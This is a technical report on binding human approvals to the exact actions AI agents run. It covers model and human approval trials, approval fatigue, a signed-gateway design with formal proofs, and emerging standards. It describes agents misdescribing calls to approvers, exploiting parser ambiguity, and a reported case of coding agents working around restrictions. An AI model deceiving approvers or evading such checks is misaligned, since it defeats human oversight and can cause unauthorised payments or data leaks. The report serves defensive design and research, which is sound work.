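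The audit covered eight mechanisms, too few to estimate how common weak binding is, and left out the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Evidence about such products comes mainly from security advisories. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes five advisories from October 2026 about coding tools whose approval check examined something other than what the tool then ran. Updates have fixed most of these flaws.

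### Two designs outside the audit

Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit separately from the ten and found it the strongest outside design they tried. Its digest covers the whole action, and it accepts each approval only once. It departs from RFC 8785, the canonical JSON scheme, by writing floating-point numbers as Python does. For example, it writes 1250.0 where RFC 8785 requires 1250.

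Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another language. That verifier would refuse an unaltered action, but the fault would not make it accept a wrong one. The project documents the difference, so a developer can plan for it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to change a signed payment in these tests. But its sample approval card shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the person approving. A developer can avoid this by showing the identifier too.

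### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some products no longer ask a person to approve most actions. In the coding agent Claude Code's auto mode, for example, an automated classifier decides whether a command may run. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. How well a model decides depends on the text it is given, and Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models from nine vendors.

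One trial used 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model received the user's task and either the agent's own description of the action or a card that trusted code generated from the call. In one example, the user wanted a report emailed to their boss. The agent's description matched the task, but the call also sent the report to a second address. All 15 models approved the request when given the description and refused it when given the card.

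| What the models read | Harmful requests refused | Range across models | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 13% to 52% | 0% |
| A trusted rendering | 98% | 90% to 100% | 16% |

The descriptions often contained nothing to object to, so the 30% doesn't mean that the models judged badly. In at least one case, a harmful request and a harmless one had exactly the same description, so no approver, not even a better model, could have told them apart. The trusted card worked because it included the facts that the descriptions left out.

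Most of the 16% comes from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled messages and files with markers such as "report placeholder". The card showed these markers, but the agent's description didn't. Several models reasonably objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those the refusal rate falls to about 2%. The flaw explains little of the models' success in refusing harmful requests. If every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have refused 92% of the harmful requests.

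The difference between 16% and 2% matters because real requests are rarely harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a model that refuses 16% of harmless requests would refuse about 160 of them for each harmful request it received, and a model that refuses 2% would refuse about 20. The harmless requests in the test were deliberately difficult, so both rates would probably be lower for ordinary ones. But real products could have a similar flaw, since a card that shows more details gives the approver more to misunderstand.

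Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, but the same researchers found that this need not hold for every approver. In a separate test, a simulated approver that compared the displayed action with the task let through 54% of harmful actions when it saw the agent's false description and 3% when it saw the trusted card. Another, programmed to believe the agent's text wherever it appeared, let through 54% in both cases, and the card helped it only when the explanation was removed.

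No people took part in any of these tests. Kodathala and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch a harmful request, and a safety case should not cite the 98% as such evidence. A model reads the whole card every time, but a person may read only the title before pressing the button. The figure also comes from only 23 handmade requests, nearly all of them recognizable as harmful from the card and the task alone.

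### Trials with people

The closest trial with people gave a much smaller improvement. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
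|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact arguments reduced the volunteers' unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points, while the trusted card had reduced the models' by 68, though the two results aren't directly comparable. In two-thirds of the unsafe requests the volunteers saw, the call looked harmless on its own. For example, a user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied the full invoice data into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name were all acceptable, so even a perfectly accurate card for that call would not have revealed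 the problem.

The last two screens showed the same facts in different arrangements. Volunteers made fewer unsafe approvals with the arranged version. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 unpaid volunteers per screen, the trial was too small to show whether the arrangement helped. The evidence is stronger that people need facts from outside the call and that reading them roughly doubles the time per decision.

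*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first wrote standing rules, such as never allowing the agent to delete anything. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which sent the decision back to them, and they then said yes. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since an action beyond the request isn't always harmful.

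A browser game produced far more data under less controlled conditions. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. On average, players missed about one threat in three. They caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved every prompt.

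The size of the sample doesn't make it representative. People chose to play, many probably after reading about the game on a programmers' forum, and one person could play several times. About 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a developer may work for weeks without meeting one. Players also knew they were being tested. Expecting threats should have made them more alert than they are at work, but time pressure and the lack of real consequences may have made them careless. The one-in-three figure therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what reviewers miss in practice, or as an upper or lower limit.

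### What developers report about their own habits

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, by their own account. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Careful code review evidently doesn't carry over to approving actions. Users can read a finished code change at leisure, but an approval prompt interrupts their work, and they have to predict what the action will do.

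Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but the survey can't show whether warnings make people careless. Respondents who inspected changes line by line reviewed several kinds of action more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a line-by-line comparison gives people something concrete to check.

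The survey's respondents were volunteers who reported their own habits. It also didn't ask whether the actions were dangerous, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be reasonable, so the 64% measures inattention rather than mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in a survey of 107 software practitioners. Asked how they handled permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. One practitioner interviewed for the study had approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do another.

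Incident reports suggest that these habits have consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31 cases, some of them among the same 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. People mostly report failures, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

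### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* explains many of these findings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure by itself is weak evidence of fatigue, though it is often quoted as a sign of it, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. A test for fatigue needs to include requests that the reviewer should refuse and compare decisions early and late in a session.

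Anthropic ran a test of this kind before making auto mode the default. The test included 1,053 dangerous commands, according to Hyrax, a website that reported the results. The human testers stopped 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as the session went on. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and people who work through long sessions may differ from those who stop early. Still, the decline is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue in people who review agent actions.

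The testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands, and the players of the browser game missed about 33%. The players expected a threat every few prompts, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody has tested this by varying only the share of threats.

Asking for approval less often is an obvious way to reduce fatigue, but the remaining prompts have to be the right ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with every prompt. Harmful actions succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system asked about no actions, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions that the system allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The strength of the fatigue was an assumption, and the policies ranked differently with other values. The simulation is mainly useful for showing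 that removing a prompt saves some of the approver's attention but leaves one kind of action without any review.

Binding can't make up for an approver's fatigue, but it does ensure that one careless click authorizes only one action.

### Whether agents exploit ambiguity on purpose

There appears to be no public report of an AI agent deliberately choosing an ambiguous encoding so that the approver and the executor would read different actions. The nearest evidence is much more general. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and found models too willing to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. It also reports that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, and that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate internal testing.

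Neither the test of 15 approvers nor the runtime audit measured how often an agent left to itself would misdescribe an action or write it ambiguously. In the test, the researchers wrote the misleading descriptions themselves, and in the audit, a stand-in replaced the model.

The lack of reports is also weak evidence that it never happens. To notice such a case, an investigator would need the original text of the call and a record of how each program parsed it. Only 20% of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, and the runtimes in the audit store an approval as a flag without a signature. Even a complete log might not show whether the agent acted deliberately, because a model can repeat a key by mistake and the call would look the same. The investigator would need further evidence, such as the ambiguity appearing repeatedly in calls that a check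 would otherwise have refused and rarely in others.

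## Requirements for an agent action format

The failures described so far suggest ten requirements for the record that carries an agent's action from proposal to execution. Most already appear in published designs. Kodathala and colleagues built a working gateway around many of them, and two authors submitted related formats to the IETF in August 2026. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines a signed approval record that outsiders can check. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) defines a short-lived token for one action that a person has approved. A key in a phone's secure hardware signs the token.

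### Building the record

Every tool needs a *closed schema*, which lists every field a call may contain and its type. The schema specifies what canonical JSON leaves open, such as whether 1250 means euros or cents. For `pay_invoice`, the amount could be a string in euros with exactly two decimals, and the account number could be limited to plain ASCII. Kodathala and colleagues allow at most one amount and one currency per call, and their gateway never adds amounts together. Otherwise, a second, negative amount could bring the total under an approval limit without reducing the payment. Somebody has to write a schema for every tool and revise it whenever the tool changes. If a tool has no schema, the gateway asks for approval of every call and notes on the card that the schema is missing.

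The parser must also *reject duplicate and unknown fields*. CouchDB's two parsers each picked a different copy of a repeated field, which let ordinary users become administrators. Thallapelly's draft requires the program that prepares an approval to fail when a field name is repeated, rather than choose one of the values. Rejecting unknown fields makes upgrades harder, because an older gateway will refuse every call with a newly added field until someone updates its schema.

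The record then needs *one unambiguous encoding*, so that equal records always produce the same bytes and different records produce different bytes. RFC 8785 and DSSE are two ways to achieve this. Thallapelly uses a third, which joins names and values with separators and puts a backslash before any separator inside a value, so that no part of a value can be mistaken for a boundary between fields. All of a firm's programs must implement the chosen encoding identically, down to details such as how they sort rare characters.

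Even a perfect encoding doesn't help if two programs parse the agent's text separately, as the two parsers in ruby-saml did with SAML responses. A *single parse* avoids this. The gateway parses the call once, and the policy check, the approval card and the payment all use the resulting object. The agent can no longer call the payment service directly, so the gateway becomes a bottleneck, and no tool works when it is down.

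Before asking for approval, the gateway *resolves references*, replacing each reference that could later change with what it points to now. This prevents a colleague from altering a pending action by changing the supplier's account while the approval is waiting. The gateway needs access to the firm's records to do this, and some approvals will lapse because a record changed in the meantime.

For the invoice, the agent still supplies only the amount, currency, account and invoice number. The gateway finds ACC-2041 in version 7 of the paper supplier's record and adds the other fields itself. Here is the result in canonical order, with spaces and line breaks added and the one-time number shortened:

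```
{"agent": "invoice-agent-2",
 "arguments": {
   "amount": "1250.00",
   "currency": "EUR",
   "invoice": "INV-118",
   "recipient": "ACC-2041",
   "supplier_record_version": "7"},
 "audience": "payments.example",
 "expires_at": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z",
 "one_time_number": "r4Xk...",
 "tool": "pay_invoice",
 "tool_version": "3.2",
 "user": "employee-31"}
```

### The approval screen

The gateway *computes the display from the same record*. If the agent or a separate web page supplies the text, the employee may approve something else, as Bybit's signers did. For the invoice, the card could look like this:

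```
PAY 1,250.00 EUR to "ACC-2041"
Account on file for this supplier since 2023

Amount       1,250.00 EUR
Recipient    "ACC-2041"
Invoice      "INV-118"
Requested    by "invoice-agent-2" for "employee-31"
Expires      4 December 2026, 10:15:00 UTC
Technical    pay_invoice 3.2 at payments.example,
             supplier record 7, request r4Xk...

Agent's explanation (not verified)            [show]

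[Refuse]                 [Approve this payment once]
```

The line about the account on file comes from version 7 of the supplier's record, the version specified in the payment record. Everything else on the card comes from the payment record. Every field of the payment record appears on the card, so two different payment records can't produce the same card.

Kodathala and colleagues follow several further rules, each meant to prevent a way a card can mislead. Text appears in quotation marks, so the word "true" can't be mistaken for a yes-or-no setting. Characters outside a permitted list appear as visible codes. A long run of blank characters appears as a marker with a count, because the blanks could push the important part of a value off the screen. Field names that the agent can choose appear with a fixed prefix in a separate part of the card, so they can't be mistaken for a label such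 as "Verified". The card's title lists every recipient, including any in less obvious fields such as a blind copy.

A full card takes longer to read and contains more that the approver can misunderstand, such as the placeholder texts in the trial with 15 models. But in a simulation, a shorter card that showed only the payee and amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card, because it omitted the subject, body and extra recipients of an email. The researchers assumed how often the simulated approver would overlook differences, so the comparison is more informative than either figure.

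### What the digest covers

The *digest covers the context as well as the arguments*. Dynamic linking in European payments covers only the amount and payee, which leaves several ways to misuse an approval. The record for the invoice closes them:

| Input to the digest | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Amount, currency, recipient, invoice | The approval covers a different payment |
| Version of the supplier's record | The payment goes through after the firm blocks the supplier |
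| Tool and tool version | A program that someone has since replaced handles the call |
| Agent | Another agent uses the approval |
| User | The approval counts toward another employee's request |
| Audience | A different service accepts the approval |
| Expiry | The approval remains usable for months |
| One-time number | One approval pays the same invoice twice |

The audience field, taken from Schrock's draft, names the service meant to act on the approval. That service compares the field with its own configured name and never takes the name from the caller. Schrock also includes a digest of the approval policy, so a signature given under one version of the policy doesn't satisfy another.

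More inputs lead to more refusals. A routine update of the payment tool invalidates every pending approval, and an employee who returns from lunch may find that a request has expired. Schrock's example allows 15 minutes. Thallapelly recommends at most two minutes between a token's creation and expiry, and requires the service to enforce its own maximum even if the token specifies a longer lifetime. Two minutes is reasonable if the clock starts when the employee presses the button, but far too short for a request that waits in a queue.

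A digest designed for another purpose may leave out information that an approval needs. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft, defines an identifier that lets two control systems recognize that they evaluated the same action. The identifier is a digest of the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. It helps match entries in two logs, but its inputs don't include the amount, so it would be unsuitable for an employee to sign.

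### Execution and refusal

After approval, the executor runs only the stored record. Several of the runtimes in the October audit ran whatever arguments were present when the task resumed. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the agent submits only an approval number, and the gateway executes its own copy of the record. The gateway therefore has to hold the credentials for every tool, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Alternatively, it can issue a short-lived signed token for the one action, which the payment service checks.

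The system must *fail closed* at every step, meaning that it blocks the action if the step fails. Otherwise an error can look like a match, as with the canonicalizer that returned an empty string when it failed. The drawback is that the firm can't pay anyone through the agent when the gateway or its database is down.

These are some of the changes that could happen between the employee's approval and the payment:

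| Change | What the system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resubmits the call with extra spaces | The record is the same | The payment goes through |
| The agent resubmits the call with "1250.01" | The digest differs | Refusal |
| The agent resubmits the call with "1250.0" | The amount breaks the schema | Refusal |
| A fault changes the stored account to ACC-2042 | The digest no longer matches the signed one | Refusal |
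| The supplier's record is now at version 8 | The digest matches, but the record has changed | Refusal |
| The agent presents the approval a second time | The one-time number has been used | Refusal |

In the fifth row, the signature and the digest are both valid, and only the revalidation just before the payment detects the change.

The service must mark an approval's one-time number as used after it checks the signature but before the payment starts. If it marks the number on receipt, anyone who intercepts an approval can damage the copy and send it in first. The signature check rejects the damaged copy, but the service then refuses the genuine approval because its number is already marked as used. In Thallapelly's procedure, the service therefore marks the number only after twelve other checks have passed. EffectMatch marks it before the payment starts.

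### The receipt

The last requirement is a *verifiable receipt*, which an auditor can check without trusting the firm's database. The audited runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag, and anyone who can write to that database can add one. A receipt for the invoice could contain:

```
{"record": { ... the record above ... },
 "approval": {
   "approver": "employee-31",
   "approved_at": "2026-12-04T10:04:12Z",
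   "signature": "..."},
 "execution": {
   "used_at": "2026-12-04T10:04:13Z",
   "result": "accepted by the bank, reference B-7730",
   "gateway_signature": "..."}}
```

The auditor computes the digest of the record and checks the employee's signature with the employee's public key. The second signature comes from the gateway, because the employee can't vouch for what happened after signing. The record lists the versions of the tool and the supplier record, so the auditor can also reconstruct the card if the firm has kept those versions.

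According to Schrock, a valid receipt shows that a key registered to the employee signed this record, and whoever keeps the register vouches for the link between the key and the person. It doesn't show that the employee understood the payment, that nobody had revoked the key by then, or that no other service used the same approval. To show what was on the screen, Schrock's draft allows a digest of the displayed text, while Thallapelly requires one and rejects any token that lacks it. Thallapelly argues that a rule requiring an accurate display can't be checked afterwards unless the signature covers the text. The digest covers only the text that the signing program prepared, so a compromised phone could still show something else.

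Receipts also accumulate sensitive information, such as whom a firm pays and why. Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that services could piece together a person's activities from the details they exchange to establish trust in that person's agent. Schrock's format can replace a sensitive value with a *salted hash*, a digest of the value combined with random data. An outsider then can't find an account number by trying every possible one, but the executor, which has the number and the random data, can still confirm that the number matches the hash.

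### The reference design and its proofs

Kodathala and colleagues call their gateway ASU, for "Agent Step-Up". When the agent requests a risky action, the gateway stores the record and returns nothing but an approval number. The agent never handles the card or the data that the phone will sign. The employee opens the approval page on a phone, reads the card and confirms with a passkey. The phone signs this value:

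c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval number, one-time number, grant digest}))

The tag marks the value as an approval of this kind. The grant digest is empty unless the employee also ticks "allow similar", which creates a standing approval. This grant fixes every argument except those it explicitly frees. It can free only an amount, up to a limit, and text, up to a length, so the recipient is always fixed. Grants reduce the number of prompts, but they also multiply mistakes. In the simulations, an approver who sometimes approved without reading let an agent reach a new recipient 30% of the time without grants and 70% with them.

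The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol and can prove that none exists, however many sessions run at once. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call and every explanation, and sees everything the gateway returns and every signature. Tamarin proved the following:

- An action executes only if the person approved that action beforehand.
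- One approval leads to at most one execution.
- Anyone with the person's public key can establish that the person's device signed exactly this digest.
- An action under a standing approval stays within the tool, recipient and maximum amount that the person approved.

The second result holds without any special assumptions. The first and fourth results depend on three assumptions, and the third result depends on only one of these, closed enrollment.

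**The approver decides from the trusted fields.** If the approver believes the agent's explanation, Tamarin finds an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice while the call pays 500 to someone else. The signature is genuine and covers the real payment, so the receipt would count against the deceived approver. No protocol can make approvers rely on the trusted fields, and the trials with people give reason to doubt that they do.

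**Only the real owner of a device can register a person's first key.** Otherwise, the agent could register its own key for an employee who doesn't have one yet and then approve its own requests. For the first registration, ASU requires a one-time code delivered by a route the agent can't use.

**The page that displays the card shows what the phone will sign.** Otherwise, the page can show one payment and have the phone sign another, much as happened at Bybit. ASU gives the agent no access to the page, but an intruder on the gateway could still swap the payments.

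The researchers removed each assumption from the model one at a time, left everything else unchanged, and confirmed that the expected attack appeared. This is good evidence that the proofs depend on the stated assumptions. Weaker designs also failed the same checks where they should. For example, a signed card written by the agent passed the check on what the device signed but failed the check on what the person approved.

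The proofs apply to a model, not to the gateway itself, which is about 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes that different actions always have different encodings and different cards. Most failures in this field break this assumption, for example when a parser drops a value or a number loses its last digit. An automated test covers the cards and is useful, but it is weaker than a proof. A firm that adopts a proven protocol therefore still has to test its own schemas, parser and card.

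Even when the protocol worked as intended in the simulations, an agent that sent many requests in one session got a harmful one approved 45 to 60% of the time. ASU limits each session to one waiting card and locks out an agent after three refusals, which reduces the number of attempts but not the chance that a given attempt succeeds. The separate phone made no measurable difference to the attacks. An equally trustworthy card on the agent's own computer did as well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and grants accounted for the differences in the other three. However, the phone is meant to protect against a compromised display on that computer, and no experiment tested this.

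### How much to canonicalize

Designers disagree about how different two calls may be and still count as the same action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) takes a broad view and describes a control layer between agents and their tools that maps all requests with the same meaning to one record. In Fatmi's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", a `deploy` call with the environment "prod" and a `release` call with the environment "production" all become the same record with the same digest.

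This lets the firm write one rule for production deployments that an agent can't avoid by choosing another tool or different wording. Records from different agent products also become comparable, so the firm can test a stricter policy on last month's requests without running them again. If the mapping or the policy check fails, Faramesh denies or postpones the request, as it did in all 200 tests of such failures.

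The drawback is that everyone has to trust the mapping, which Fatmi lists among the parts of the system that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. In a second example from the same paper, three versions of an email request get the same digest, although one has a space at the end of the message and an additional field with an empty value. Neither difference matters in that email, but a space at the end of a password does matter, and an additional field may mean something to a tool that the mapping's developer didn't know about. In another test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced one digest, which shows that the mapping avoids needless refusals. A tester would have to start from requests with different meanings to rule out the more dangerous error, in which two different actions share a digest.

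Exact-byte approval removes the need to trust a mapping. But if an agent loses its place in a task and writes the call again, it will often use a slightly different form, and the employee gets another prompt for the same payment. These extra prompts add to approval fatigue, so the stricter rule also creates a safety risk.

Storing the record removes much of this conflict. In ASU, an agent that resumes its task presents the approval number, so it doesn't matter how it would have written the call the second time. ASU also does some mapping before the approval. It makes file paths absolute, writes email addresses in lowercase and reduces web addresses to their main parts, and the employee sees and approves the result. If the gateway executes that same result, any detail lost in the mapping is also missing from the action. It is dangerous for the executor to keep the original request and check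 only that its mapped form has an approved digest, because anything the mapping ignores can then change unnoticed.

A broad mapping is most useful for deciding which rule applies. If it fails to recognize a production deployment, the request might skip approval altogether, so unrecognized requests should go to a person. A narrow canonical form is safer for the approval itself. Schrock's draft makes a similar division. The signature covers the plain canonical record, and the mapping serves only to compare that record with an action in another system's format. If the mapping is missing, fails or loses information, the two don't count as a match.

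### Shell commands and free text

A shell command is a line of text that a program called a shell interprets. The shell may expand wildcards, insert variables and start other programs, so the same line can do different things on different machines or at different times. ASU avoids part of this problem by storing the command as a list, the program first and then each argument as a separate item, so that a space or symbol in a file name can't turn into a new instruction. It also resolves links in file paths, but this is reliable only if the command runs on the gateway's own machine.

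The schema helps with a command such as deleting one named file, but not when an argument is itself a program. For example, a command may start an interpreter and pass it code, which the schema can describe only as text. ASU marks such commands on the card, which warns the employee but doesn't explain the code. Scripts pose a related problem because the command contains only the script's name. The record can include a digest of the script's contents, but scripts load other files, and it may be impossible to list everything a command depends on.

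It is usually better to give the agent a narrower tool. An agent that needs to clear old log files can have a `delete_logs` tool that takes a date and works only in a fixed folder, and its approval card can list the files it would delete. Developers will still want a general shell for some work. In those cases, it makes more sense to limit the damage a command can do than to expect the employee to predict its effects. For instance, the system can run the command on a copy of the files and ask the employee to approve the differences.

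Free text, such as the body of an email, is easy to bind because the record can hold the exact characters and the digest covers them all. The format should not normalize this text, as even a change of spacing can matter in a contract or a piece of code. However, no schema can check whether a message reveals a secret or promises a discount, so the employee has to read it, and a long message on a phone gets little attention. ASU shortens long values, warns that it has done so and lets the reader expand them.

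Short texts such as a payment reference can have a length limit and a restricted character set. For longer ones, the card can at least show what a program can check, such as the recipients, the attachments and whether the firm has written to this address before. Standing approvals are risky here. An ASU grant can leave the text unrestricted except for a maximum length, and Tamarin's results don't cover what the agent then writes.

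### Conformance tests

A *conformance test* checks whether a product follows a specification. For an action format, most tests should confirm that the system refuses something, because a system that accepts every request also handles every valid request correctly. Each of the ten requirements has a simple test:

| Requirement | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed schema | Omit a required field, or use the wrong type | Refusal |
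| No duplicate or unknown fields | Repeat a field, or add one | Refusal |
| One encoding | Encode sample records in every language the firm uses | The published digests |
| Single parse | Compare the values that the policy check, card and executor used | Identical values |
| Resolved references | Change the supplier's record while the request waits | Refusal |
| Display from the record | Change each field in turn | A different card each time |
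| Digest with context | Change each input in turn | A different digest each time |
| Stored record only | Change the arguments after approval | Refusal, or execution of the original |
| Fail closed | Switch off the policy service | No execution |
| Verifiable receipt | Give an outsider the receipt and the public keys | The receipt verifies, and an altered one doesn't |

Sample records have to include unusual data. RFC 8785 sorts field names by their UTF-16 values, while Thallapelly's format sorts them by their UTF-8 values. The two orders are the same for ordinary English names, so a program with the wrong sorting rule would pass every test that used only such names. Microsoft's toolkit has a similar problem with numbers, which tests that use only whole numbers might not reveal.

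Each test should also check the reason for a refusal. If a sample approval has expired, the system will refuse it even if it cannot detect the changed amount, so the test passes for the wrong reason. Thallapelly recommends a distinct reason for each failed check, and suggests running all the checks and reporting every failure. The service should withhold these details from an untrusted caller where they would reveal, for instance, whether a particular key is registered.

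Several projects publish tests. Schrock's draft refers to a conformance suite and to formal models that run automatically with each change, and Kodathala and colleagues released 410 test functions with their gateway. AgentBoundary, a website by an unidentified author that offers a receipt format, has a suite of ten scenarios, each named after the failure it prevents. A suite written by the designer of a format tends to cover the failures the designer had in mind. Differential testing, as in the Berlin and Aalto studies, is a useful addition because it can find disagreements that nobody thought to test for.

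### Standards work in late 2026

None of these formats is a standard yet. The drafts by Schrock and Thallapelly are individual submissions to the IETF, which anyone can make and which expire after six months unless renewed. The work that IETF groups have taken up mostly concerns who an agent is and what it may access, not action formats. WIMSE, the IETF's group on the identity of software services, has adopted one such draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol.

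Many of those existing standards belong to OAuth, which lets an application use part of someone's account without knowing the password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a proposal for an application to sign its web requests with its own key, so that a thief couldn't use a stolen access token without that key. This would tie a request to the software that sends it, but not to a person's approval of its contents. The OAuth group has also started to look at single actions. The IETF's (2026) materials for the group's July meeting include a presentation on a "transaction authorization challenge" and an analysis of what agents need that OAuth lacks.

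*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed in May that audit records link a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, the authorization and the execution. In November, the IETF held an exploratory session in San Francisco on tracing what agents do and on whose behalf. Linked audit records would need a way to refer to one exact action, so a group that took up this work might also have to choose a canonical form.

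NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on the next steps.

The Model Context Protocol's current version dates from July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements to how the protocol uses OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. These refinements again govern access to a server. A server can ask the user questions through a feature called elicitation, by sending a message and a form for the client to display. Kodathala and colleagues found that the Python library passes the server's message on unchanged. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced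 identical requests to the user. The protocol's documentation directs sensitive questions to a separate mode that opens a web page. A developer who uses the simple form for approvals has to build the card and the binding on top of it.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification describes eight points in an agent's work at which a policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or pass it to someone else. It also sets rules for what happens when a check fails. Such a specification can determine when to ask for approval, and an action format would define what the approval covers.

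A firm that can't wait for a standard can build on one of the drafts, but it should store the draft's revision number with each receipt. The tenth revision of Schrock's draft mentioned the audience in its summary but left it out of the example record, and the eleventh added it. An auditor who applies the rules of one revision to a receipt made under another could reject a genuine approval.
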